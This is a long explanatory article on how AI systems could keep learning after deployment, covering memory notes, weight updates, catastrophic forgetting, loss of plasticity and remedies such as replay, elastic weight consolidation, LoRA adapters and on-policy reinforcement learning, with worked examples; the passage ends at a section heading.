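# Continual learning and evolutionary learning: how AI systems could keep improving after deployment

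## What does it mean for an AI system to learn after deployment?

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep learning from new experience and retain what it learns, without losing its earlier abilities. People learn this way all their lives. Most AI systems do so weakly or not at all. A developer trains a model, freezes it, tests it and releases it, and the model is still the same after millions of conversations. Researchers and companies are trying to change that. Some let systems learn from what they encounter in use, and others work on evolutionary and open-ended methods, which produce variants of a system and build on the ones worth keeping.

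### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the development of a general-purpose AI system as a series of stages. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train a model on it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no specific purpose. In post-training, they adapt the model to its intended use, alternating between training and testing until the results meet their specifications. They then build the model into a product, release it, and continue to monitor and update it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so companies do not repeat the whole process each time a programming library changes.

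Training works on the model's weights. The model is a neural network, which passes data through many layers of simple connected units, and each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Together the weights determine how the model responds. To train them, a program shows the network an example (a passage of text with the next word hidden, say), compares the network's guess with the right answer, and computes a loss, a number that grows as the guess gets worse. It then calculates, for every weight at once, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This slope is the gradient, and each weight takes a small step against it:

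new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Over billions or trillions of examples, these small steps add up to a network that can translate or write code.

Reinforcement learning is used for the many tasks that have no single right answer to compare the model's output with. The model attempts the task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For a coding task, the check may be whether the program passes its tests.

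When training ends, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and releases it. The released model is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change, but its answers can still vary a great deal because they also depend on the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. The window holds the user's request, the conversation so far, and any files or instructions the product adds. If the window includes a company's style guide, for example, the model will write in that company's style.

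A model on its own only turns input into output. Developers surround it with a scaffold of code, prompts and tools, which can make it an agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal over many steps. An agent might read files, run a command and use the result to choose its next action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference between model and system with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The difference matters for learning because a system can change while the model inside it stays the same.

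### What counts as continual learning

An AI system is a continual learner if it is updated while in use and the updates persist. These updates can change any of five parts of the system. Training on recent interactions changes its weights, and a growing record of earlier attempts changes what is in its context window. An agent can also add to an external memory of notes, files or databases, which it writes and reads across sessions while its weights stay fixed. It can change its scaffold, for example to draft a plan before editing code. It can also write a new tool, such as a small program for reading a company's log files, and keep it for later.

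Many systems already meet that test, some only barely. An effective continual learner updates often, learns something useful from few experiences, and keeps its old skills as it gains new ones. A system that needs ten thousand corrections to learn what a new colleague learns from one is still a continual learner, though a poor one. A system can also lose what it has learned, in different ways. A lesson held only in the context window is lost when the session ends. Updating the weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new sharply damages abilities the network already had.

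The research field that gave continual learning its name studied a somewhat narrower problem. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes it as one in which the data change over time and the learner cannot freely go back to earlier data, because of privacy restrictions or limited memory or computing power. Without the restriction on earlier data, a developer could train on old and new data together. Researchers use the results of this joint training as the standard upper bound for their methods.

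Releasing a new version also changes the weights, as does fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a released model further on a chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) leave out both new releases and one-off fine-tuning because neither has the "continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience" that concerns them. In each case, someone decides to train the model, assembles the data and runs the training, after which the weights are fixed again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, uses "continual fine-tuning" for the routine updates that developers make after release, most of which would count as new releases under the stricter usage.

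### One coding assistant at four levels

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by where adaptation happens. They start from a frozen baseline and add three levels of learning: within a session, through a store that lasts across sessions, and through changes to the model's parameters. A session is everything that happens in one context window, and a turn is one exchange within it.

They also express the idea formally. After turn *t* of session *s*, a system has an internal state *z*, which may include earlier messages, stored notes and weights. It draws its output for an input *x* from a probability distribution, p(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system, *z* stays at its starting value, so the same question has the same distribution of answers for every user on every day. In a system that learns, an update rule changes *z* in response to the input, the output and feedback from the environment,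 so the distribution of answers to the same question may change from one day to the next.

Suppose a programmer is using a coding assistant on a project whose tests fail unless a certain database is running on the programmer's machine. On Monday the assistant runs the tests without the database, they fail, and the programmer explains why.

A strictly frozen assistant handles each query independently. If the programmer explains in a query that the tests need the database, the assistant can use that explanation to answer it. But if the programmer sends a new request without the explanation, a minute later or the next day, the assistant runs the tests without the database again.

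When the assistant learns within a session, the explanation stays in its context window, and it starts the database first for the rest of Monday's session. On Tuesday the programmer opens a new session and has to explain it all again. Anthropic states in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that each session begins with a fresh context window. Even within a session, Claude Code can lose an instruction that the user gave only in the conversation when it condenses a long conversation.

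Whether this level counts as continual learning depends partly on how long a session lasts. A lesson lost within a day is hardly persistent. But if a context window could hold months of work on one project, a lesson in it would last as long as anyone needed it, and the objection that such lessons don't persist would be much weaker.

With a store that lasts across sessions, the assistant can start the database on Tuesday without being reminded. Claude Code has two kinds of store. People write instruction files, which the agent loads at the start of a session, and the agent writes its own notes from the user's corrections and preferences. Only the notes are really a case of the system learning, because people maintain the instruction files. Anthropic gives an example almost identical to this one, in which a user asks Claude to remember that some tests require a local database and Claude saves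 the fact. The next session loads the first 200 lines of an index to the notes, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is less, and the agent opens more detailed files when it needs them.

The lesson is now in a plain text file that the programmer can read, correct or delete. But the file stays on one machine, so a colleague's assistant doesn't have the lesson about the database. The model also receives the notes as context, so it may fail to act on them.

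One way for an AI system to learn after deployment is to update its weights. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, does this with its coding model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process, which uses reinforcement learning (RL). Cursor collects billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, from users' interactions with the current version of the model. It turns the users' responses into reward scores, uses those scores to calculate how to adjust all the weights, and tests the new version. If the tests show no significant loss of ability, Cursor releases it. Each round takes about five hours.

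By Tuesday, the programmer may be working with a checkpoint several steps later than Monday's. Monday's correction was one faint signal among a huge number, so the most it is likely to leave behind is a slightly stronger tendency to check for missing services before running tests, in everybody's projects. The model has probably lost the particular fact about this project and this database. The programmer can't check what it kept by opening a file, or remove it by deleting a line.

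Cursor's loop is also hard to classify. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* says that no one yet ships "true online weight updates from user data at scale". Cursor does ship weight updates from user data, so the claim holds only if "online" means that the weights change after each interaction. Cursor updates them in batches and tests each batch. Excluding the loop because every checkpoint could be called a new release seems too strict, since the loop learns from users' experience and repeats several times a day. It is more accurate to say that Composer as a product learns continually, although each copy of it stays frozen until the next checkpoint replaces it.

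The five parts of an agent do not match the levels exactly. Pacchiardi and colleagues count the connections between a system's components as parameters, so an assistant that rewrote its own scaffold to check for databases would belong with the weight-changing systems even if its weights did not change. They group saved skills (reusable instructions for a type of task) with external storage. A system can also combine levels. For example, an assistant might hold today's conversation in its context window, last month's corrections in its notes and a year of other people's corrections in its weights.

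The levels show whether copies of the same product stay the same after deployment. Once each copy keeps its own notes or weights, an assistant at a bank and an assistant at a games studio become different systems, and a test of the version the developer released doesn't fully cover either. The levels don't measure how much a system learns. A well-kept set of notes can improve a system more than a clumsy weight update, and researchers disagree about whether the most demanding kinds of learning need weight updates at all.

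### Evolutionary and open-ended learning

Evolutionary learning improves something by making variants of it, scoring them and building further variants from those selected. It can be applied to a network's weights, a prompt, a computer program or an agent's scaffold. Language models suit this work because they can both produce variations on an existing example and judge which ones look novel and interesting enough to pursue, as *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out.

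Open-ended learning is meant to keep producing new results instead of stopping at one goal. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products novel and learnable. The products are novel if they keep surprising the observer, and learnable if studying earlier ones makes later ones easier to predict. Whether a system is open-ended therefore depends on the observer. A system that keeps producing new aircraft designs can be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them.

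An open-ended system differs from a continual learner mainly in that it generates its own challenges instead of adapting to whatever its users and surroundings bring. The two kinds of learning overlap when a system that sets its own tasks also has to retain what it learned from earlier ones.

### Why developers want systems that improve in use

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that today's models are largely "frozen" after training and cannot learn continuously from experience once deployed. He counted this among the reasons they fall short of general intelligence (Gaurav, 2026). A month earlier, he had said that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning "out in the wild" after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026).

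The commercial case for continual learning is that it could make AI systems useful in the way employees are. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* attributes much of the value of human workers to their ability to learn bit by bit, and warns that a continual learner at scale could greatly speed up changes in the labour market. A company's agents also collectively meet far more situations than any one worker, but most of that experience is lost if every session starts afresh.

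Real use provides evidence that developers find hard to produce themselves. Companies train coding models largely in simulated programming environments, and Jackson and colleagues observe that it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it. Learning from real people's reactions, such as keeping an edit or complaining about it, removes the error that comes from simulating users. Hughes and colleagues argue that high-quality text and images for training may soon run short, and that a system must eventually form its own explanations and test them against evidence if it is to keep making discoveries.

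Axios used the term "recursive self-improvement" for models that learn as they go, but the term means AI improving AI, so that each gain helps produce the next. An assistant that remembers a database has improved, but it is no better at making further improvements. Learning after deployment becomes recursive self-improvement if the skill a system picks up in use is AI research, including research into better ways for such systems to learn.

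## Why does new learning erase old learning in a neural network?

A neural network holds everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, so training on something new changes weights that its old answers also depend on. This causes catastrophic forgetting. By contrast, when a coding assistant adds a line to its notes file, the other lines stay as they were. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, points out that sharing weights also makes networks useful, since it lets them generalise to new cases and cope with damaged input.

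Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought the problem to researchers' attention in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one, such as 9 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on 17 sums involving two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by 15.

People forget too, but less abruptly than neural networks. In an older experiment that French describes, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal"), then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually.

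### Forgetting in a model with two weights

A model with only two weights can forget in the same way. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. The model has learned the weights (1, 1), which give this answer, since 1 + 1 = 2. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3, but the model outputs 1.

Training on B takes small steps against the gradient of the loss, here (output − 3)². The gradient is 2(w₁ − 3) for w₁ and zero for w₂, because x₂ is 0 and so w₂ has no effect on the output. With a step size of 0.25, w₁ goes from 1 to 2, then to 2.5 and 2.75, approaching 3, while w₂ stays at 1. The weights (3, 1) solve task B, but on task A they now give 3 + 1 = 4.

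The model could have learned task B without forgetting task A, since the weights (3, −1) solve both (3 − 1 = 2 and 3 + 0 = 3). Training on B alone didn't reach these weights because the loss contained only B's error, so nothing pushed w₂ down to offset the rise in w₁. Training on both tasks together would have reached them.

The damage depends on how much the two inputs overlap. A training step on B changes the answer to A in proportion to the product of the inputs, 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. If B's input had been (1, −1), the product would have been 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. Training would then have moved the weights to (2.5, −0.5), which give 3 on the new task and still 2 on A. In a larger network, the damage depends on the overlap between internal patterns of activity. French reports that almost all the early remedies tried to reduce this overlap, for example by letting only a few units respond to each input,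 but networks built that way generalised less well.

Real networks are also less predictable than this one. French describes "weight cliffs", places where even a small change to the weights badly disrupts what the network had learned.

### Measuring what a model keeps

To measure forgetting, researchers test a model on every task after each stage of training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, arrange the results in a grid, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after the model has learned task i. Here is an invented example with three tasks, in percent:

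| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After learning task 1 | 80 | 20 | 12 |
| After learning task 2 | 90 | 85 | 24 |
| After learning task 3 | 60 | 75 | 90 |

Four standard measures follow from the grid. T is the number of tasks, and b(j) is the accuracy on task j before any training.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average final accuracy | 1/T × Σ R(T, j), over all tasks | (60 + 75 + 90) / 3 = 75 |
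| Forgetting | 1/(T − 1) × Σ [best earlier R(i, j) − R(T, j)], over all tasks but the last | (30 + 10) / 2 = 20 |
| Backward transfer | 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], over all tasks but the last | (−20 − 10) / 2 = −15 |
| Forward transfer | 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(j − 1, j) − b(j)], over all tasks but the first | (10 + 14) / 2 = 12 |

Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks, and forward transfer is the head start that earlier learning gives on later tasks. Forgetting and backward transfer differ in this example because learning task 2 raised the score on task 1 from 80 to 90. Backward transfer compares the final score of 60 with the original 80, so it misses the 10 points the model gained and then lost. To count such losses, *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) proposed the forgetting measure, which compares the final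 score with the peak.

An average score can still hide forgetting in a language model. If a model learns the name of one US president and forgets another, its score stays the same. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore count the questions that a model got right before further training and wrong after it. They also subtract the changes expected from chance, because a model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions would appear to forget 25% of them between two tests.

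### Erased, or only out of reach?

A network that gives a wrong answer may still retain the knowledge behind the right one. Early researchers found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, though French notes that some forgetting was more complete.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B, and then on biographies of new people whose details overlapped only with those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed, then partly recovered even though the model was never trained on group A again, and finally declined slowly.

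Their explanation is that early training on the new facts shifts the model's representations of all facts in one common direction, towards the answers that are frequent in the new data. The representations of the old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the model can no longer retrieve the facts from them. Language models contain a normalisation step that rescales a layer's activity to a fixed size, so a large common shift shrinks the differences between facts. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this shrinking makes the new answers worse too, and training reverses the shift. Smaller changes to the representation of each old fact continue to accumulate, and these cause the lasting loss.

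Removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model, which is good evidence that the facts had survived. But the recovery depends on the data. When the new people's details overlapped with those of both groups, recall of both groups declined.

### When a network stops learning

A network that trains for long enough can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired its 1,000 classes into a long series of two-way classification tasks, such as cats against houses, then stop signs against school buses. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 images and was then tested on 200 others. The tasks don't get harder, so a falling score means the network is getting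 worse at learning.

On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen close to or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

A test on CIFAR-100, another image collection, ruled out forgetting as the cause. The network received five new classes at a time and kept training on all the old ones. Its earlier training helped at first but became a handicap after 40 classes. Once it had all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on the same images. The failure was worse in reinforcement learning. Under constant conditions, a simulated ant-like robot improved at walking over about 3 million training steps, then deteriorated, and after 20 million steps it was failing every time. Amii, the Canadian institute where several of the researchers work, says a network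 in this state also can't relearn what it has forgotten.

Inside the declining networks, Dohare and colleagues found that:

- Some units had died, meaning that they output zero for every example. A dead unit has a gradient of zero, so training no longer changes its incoming weights. In a series of 800 digit-recognition tasks, up to 25% of units died.
- The weights had grown, which tends to slow learning.
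- Many of the remaining units had become nearly redundant, leaving less variety to build on.

These three changes explain only part of the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches units off during training, increased that loss without noticeably worsening any of the three.

The researchers' remedy is continual backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation is the standard procedure for calculating a network's gradients. The new version adds a running score for how much each hidden unit contributes:

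utility = 0.99 × previous utility + 0.01 × |unit's output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

From time to time the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest utility in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The zeros keep the new unit from affecting the network's outputs at first, but they also give it a utility of zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates to give it time to become useful. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, replacing about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512 was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. Penalising large weights, a much simpler remedy, also kept networks learning over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks, though not quite as well.

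### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

Richard Sutton, a co-author of the study, later went further, calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He said this in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, where he appeared with Khurram Javed, the co-founder of his company Oak Lab.

The 2024 experiments measured how well networks learned new tasks, so they don't show that the algorithm prevents forgetting. The ImageNet test didn't go back to old pairs of classes, and the CIFAR-100 network kept all its old data. The algorithm might cause some forgetting, because a unit that matters only for an old skill will look useless while the network trains on something else. The study also didn't cover large language models. The researchers judged a systematic test impossible when a single training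 run cost millions of dollars.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us from Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, have since run such a test on smaller language models. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters (mostly weights) on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how fast it learned, and threw the copy away. Every model eventually got worse at picking up Vietnamese, the smaller ones sooner. The two smallest declined straight after the first cycle, while larger ones improved for a while first. The point where the decline began roughly followed

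T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling the size of a model thus delays the decline by about 77%. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts trouble after 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion, after about 9 trillion. Those are long extrapolations, though they fit earlier findings that one-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens.

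The three smallest models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages also lost plasticity, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. No single internal symptom tracked the decline. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse without any such increase in inactive units.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues list continual backpropagation as a possible remedy but didn't test it, so Sutton's cure is still a prediction at the scale of large language models. Other methods may overcome forgetting first. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) almost eliminated it in a one-billion-parameter model by having the model rehearse text it had generated itself.

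### Stability against plasticity

A network that resists change is less likely to forget old tasks but struggles to learn new ones. Researchers have called this the stability–plasticity dilemma since Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s, according to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*. In the two-weight model, holding both weights near (1, 1) would protect task A but leave task B unlearned.

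Chaudhry and colleagues measure this effect as intransigence, the gap in score on the newest task between the continual learner and a model trained on all the data together. If a jointly trained model scored 94% on task 3 in the example above, the continual learner's 90% would mean an intransigence of 4 points. Intransigence differs from the decay that Dohare and colleagues found, because heavy protection of old skills raises it even in a network that hasn't decayed.

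Marek and colleagues argue that learning need not cause forgetting if training includes some signal to preserve old behaviour and the model has spare capacity. The two-weight model illustrates both conditions. The weights (3, −1) solve both A and B, and training would have reached them if it had included a signal from A. But a task C with input (0, 1) and target 5 would require w₂ to be 5, while A and B together require it to be −1, so solving all three tasks takes a model with more weights.

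To test this, Marek and colleagues trained small models on Spanish while penalising changes to their existing predictions. A model that had previously seen 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English. One that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter had almost no spare capacity, so it could improve its Spanish only by losing English.

### Do larger models forget less?

If forgetting depends on spare capacity, larger models should forget less, and mostly they do. Marek and colleagues found this among models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports much less forgetting in a 7-billion-parameter model than in the half-billion-parameter version, and forgetting generally increased with the amount of fine-tuning data. Harmon and colleagues examined almost 30 combinations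 of real models and training methods and found low to moderate forgetting in most of them, usually declining somewhat with model size.

One suggested reason is that internal representations overlap less as models grow, an idea that *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) takes from earlier research. Larger models would then be closer to the case in the two-weight model where the product of the inputs was zero. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, saw a similar pattern in simple image networks. Wider networks reused fewer of the units that earlier training had used, and learned later tasks better.

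Other results suggest that larger models do not forget less. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) tested models of 1.1 billion to 7.1 billion parameters on a sequence of tasks and found that the larger ones forgot more, possibly because they started with higher scores and had more to lose. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that larger models started out more capable, but that models of every size tested lost substantial earlier ability when supervised fine-tuning brought them to high accuracy on science questions. Forgetting also depends on how much a model learns. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), the loss on the new task strongly predicted the amount of forgetting, so a fair comparison between models has to hold that loss equal.

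The balance of evidence favours larger models, but size is a poor guide unless the amount of training data is also known. When Harwani and Zheng gave larger language models correspondingly more data, being larger was no longer enough. At 100 million, 500 million and a billion parameters, models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at English than models that had started with English. Developers also often train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, by Marek and colleagues' account, to make them cheap to run, which leaves little capacity for anything new. A product that learns from its users for years keeps adding data to a fixed number of weights, so even a model that starts with spare capacity could eventually run out.

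## How can a model's weights be updated without losing earlier skills?

In the two-weight model, training on task B alone broke task A because B's loss contained no information about which changes would damage A. Any method for protecting old skills has to supply that information. A developer can keep A's data, record which weights A depends on, store the new learning in separate weights, or block changes to the parts of the network that A uses. Several newer methods for language models keep the model's answers close to its earlier ones without limiting changes to the weights.

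### Replay

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In the two-weight model, each training step then adds A's gradient to B's. With the same step size of 0.25, the first step takes w₁ from 1 to 2 as before, because A's error is still zero. The model now outputs 3 on task A, which is 1 too high, so on the second step A's gradient pushes both weights down. This cancels B's upward push on w₁, so w₁ stays at 2 while w₂ drops to 0.5. Over further steps, w₁ rises and w₂ falls until they reach (3, −1), the weights that solve both tasks.

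Replay requires keeping the old data and training on it again. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) called this impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store of examples has to grow with them. *Sculpting subspaces* (2025), by researchers at the software company Red Hat, notes that if the store has a fixed size, each task gets a smaller share of it as tasks accumulate, and old skills gradually fade. It adds that licences and privacy law can forbid keeping the data at all. Language models also go through many rounds of training, and *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that replay becomes much harder when it has to preserve both the knowledge from pretraining and the later training in following instructions.

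Marek and colleagues had the model generate its own rehearsal text, which removes the need to store old training data but still requires the extra training. Dohare and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment showed that replay also doesn't preserve plasticity, the ability to keep learning new things.

### Penalties on changing important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which replaces the old data with a short record of what the old task needs. When training on task A ends, the developer saves each weight's value, wᵢ*, and a number Fᵢ for how much A depends on that weight. Training on task B then minimises

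L(w) = L_B(w) + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where L_B is the loss on task B and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most. Fᵢ comes from a quantity called the Fisher information. Near the bottom of A's loss it equals the second derivative, which measures how steeply the loss rises as that weight moves away.

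In the two-weight model, A's loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Its second derivative is 2 for either weight, so F₁ and F₂ are both 2. With λ = 1, training on B minimises

(w₁ − 3)² + (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²

which is lowest at (2, 1). The model then outputs 3 on task A, where the answer is 2, and 2 on task B, where the answer is 3. Changing λ doesn't help. A larger λ reduces the error on A and increases the error on B by the same amount, so the two errors always add up to 2.

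EWC misses the solution because it treats each weight separately. Raising w₁ by 2 and lowering w₂ by 2 leaves A's answer unchanged, but EWC penalizes both changes. A penalty that included the interaction between the weights would be (change in w₁ + change in w₂)², which is zero at (3, −1). But the full table of interactions has one entry for every pairing of weights, or a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights, so EWC keeps only the table's diagonal, which has one number per weight.

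EWC does better when some weights matter much more than others. If A's input had been (0, 1), F₁ would have been zero and w₁ could have moved freely to 3, whereas an equal penalty on every weight would still have stopped it at 2. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the two penalties on a series of handwritten-digit recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. The equal penalty protected the old task but left too little room to learn the new one, while EWC learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found much less forgetting with EWC too, but slightly worse learning on new tasks.

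A harder test used ten Atari video games, each worth up to 1 point for human-level play. With ordinary training, the agent never scored above 1 point in total, because learning each new game erased what it had learned from the previous one. With EWC, the agent learned to play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks would have. Keeping a buffer of recent play and a few specific weights for each game also helped the agent.

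To find out why the agent fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to a network trained on one game, limited to changes that should have been harmless according to the Fisher numbers. The noise still affected the score, so they concluded that EWC underestimates how much some weights matter.

### Separate weights for new learning

An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while the main model stays frozen. The most popular kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Many of a language model's weights form large grids, and LoRA adds the product of two thin grids to each large one. A 2,048 by 2,048 grid has about 4.2 million weights, but an adapter for it with a thickness (or "rank") of 8 needs only 2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768. A whole adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer.

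In the two-weight model, an adapter for task B could add (2, 0) to the frozen weights (1, 1). The model gets task B right with the adapter attached and task A right without it. But if the adapter is attached during task A, the model outputs 4, the same mistake that ordinary training produced. Separate adapters therefore prevent forgetting only if the system can identify each input's task. This is easy when a company runs one adapter per customer, but much harder when a conversation moves from a contract to a programming error.

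If each task has its own adapter, their number grows as tasks are added, and a small adapter can't hold much. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less. Training the same adapter on successive tasks removes the protection against forgetting, because each task overwrites what the adapter learned from the previous one.

### Limits on which changes an update can make

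A developer can also train the main model but block the changes most likely to damage earlier skills. Red Hat's researchers do this with singular value decomposition, which breaks a grid of weights into separate directions and gives each one a strength. They assume that the strong directions hold existing knowledge, so before each training step they remove the part of the gradient that lies along them.

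The weights (1, 1) have a single strong direction, (1, 1) itself. B's first gradient is (−4, 0), and its part along (1, 1) is (−2, −2). Removing that part leaves (−2, 2), and a step of 0.25 against it takes the weights to (1.5, 0.5). These still add up to 2, so the answer to A hasn't changed. Further steps lead to (3, −1), the same solution that replay found, but this method uses none of A's data.

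That result depends on where training on A ended. The weights (2, 0) would also have solved A, but their strong direction is (1, 0). B's gradient lies entirely along that direction, so the method would have removed all of it and the model could not have learned B. A direction's strength is only a rough guide to how much the old tasks depend on it.

Red Hat's researchers compared the main families of methods on T5-large, an older language model with about 770 million parameters. The model learned a sequence of 5 or 15 text classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic.

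| Method | Accuracy, 5 tasks (%) | Accuracy, 15 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on each task in turn | 28.5 | 7.4 |
| One LoRA adapter, retrained for each task | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| EWC | 48.7 | 45.1 |
| Replay | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| A new LoRA adapter for each task | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| New LoRA adapters kept at right angles to earlier ones | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| Red Hat's method | 75.9 | 71.3 |

In its post, the company says it has "solved" continual learning in language models, but its method beat the best earlier one by only 0.1 points on the short sequence and 1.7 on the long one. Replay's score depends on how much old data the store can hold. The unprotected methods did badly on 15 tasks, and this is the clearest result.

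### Why on-policy reinforcement learning forgets less

Developers usually teach a language model a new skill by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, or by reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* compared the two on a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and choosing the right software tool for a request. Six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding measured how well the model kept its earlier skills. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the best trade-off each method offered between learning a new task and keeping those skills.

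With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tests stayed almost level as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but worsened old ones, most sharply in mathematics. The same pattern appeared in a 7-billion-parameter robot model that learned to pick up a can and was tested on its older skill of opening and closing drawers.

The explanation is that reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, meaning data produced by the current version of the model being trained. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, X and Y. The model answers X 30% of the time, Y 10% of the time, and gives a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards X and Y equally, so in the ideal case the model keeps its three-to-one ratio and ends up answering X 75% of the time and Y 25% of the time. If a human expert wrote Y in every example, supervised fine-tuning would push the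 model towards 100% Y.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the answers have moved:

KL = Σ new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

The divergence is ln 2.5, or about 0.92, for reinforcement learning and ln 10, or about 2.30, for supervised fine-tuning. Both models now answer correctly every time, but the supervised model has moved much further from its starting point. *RL's Razor* proves that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward settles on the correct solution with the smallest divergence.

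This divergence, measured only on the new task, also predicts how much the model forgets of everything else. In a small image network, a curve based on it explained 93% of the variation in forgetting, or 96% when the old and new probabilities in the formula were swapped. In the language models the fit was looser, at 71%.

The distance the weights moved was a much poorer guide. Even with each change weighted by its Fisher information, as in EWC, this distance explained only 58%. A large change in the weights can have little effect on behaviour while a small one disrupts it, which may partly explain why penalties on weights give such mixed results.

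Two further tests support the explanation. The first examined whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it uses on-policy data or because it also learns from wrong answers. A version that ignored wrong answers forgot roughly as little as the full method, while a method that learned from wrong answers in a fixed dataset forgot roughly as much as supervised fine-tuning. For the second test, the researchers worked out which correct labels would change the small image network's answers least. After supervised fine-tuning on those labels, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on how much the answers change, and on-policy training is one way to limit that change. *RL's Razor* does not explain why a larger change damages unrelated skills, and it leaves open whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

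### Self-distillation fine-tuning

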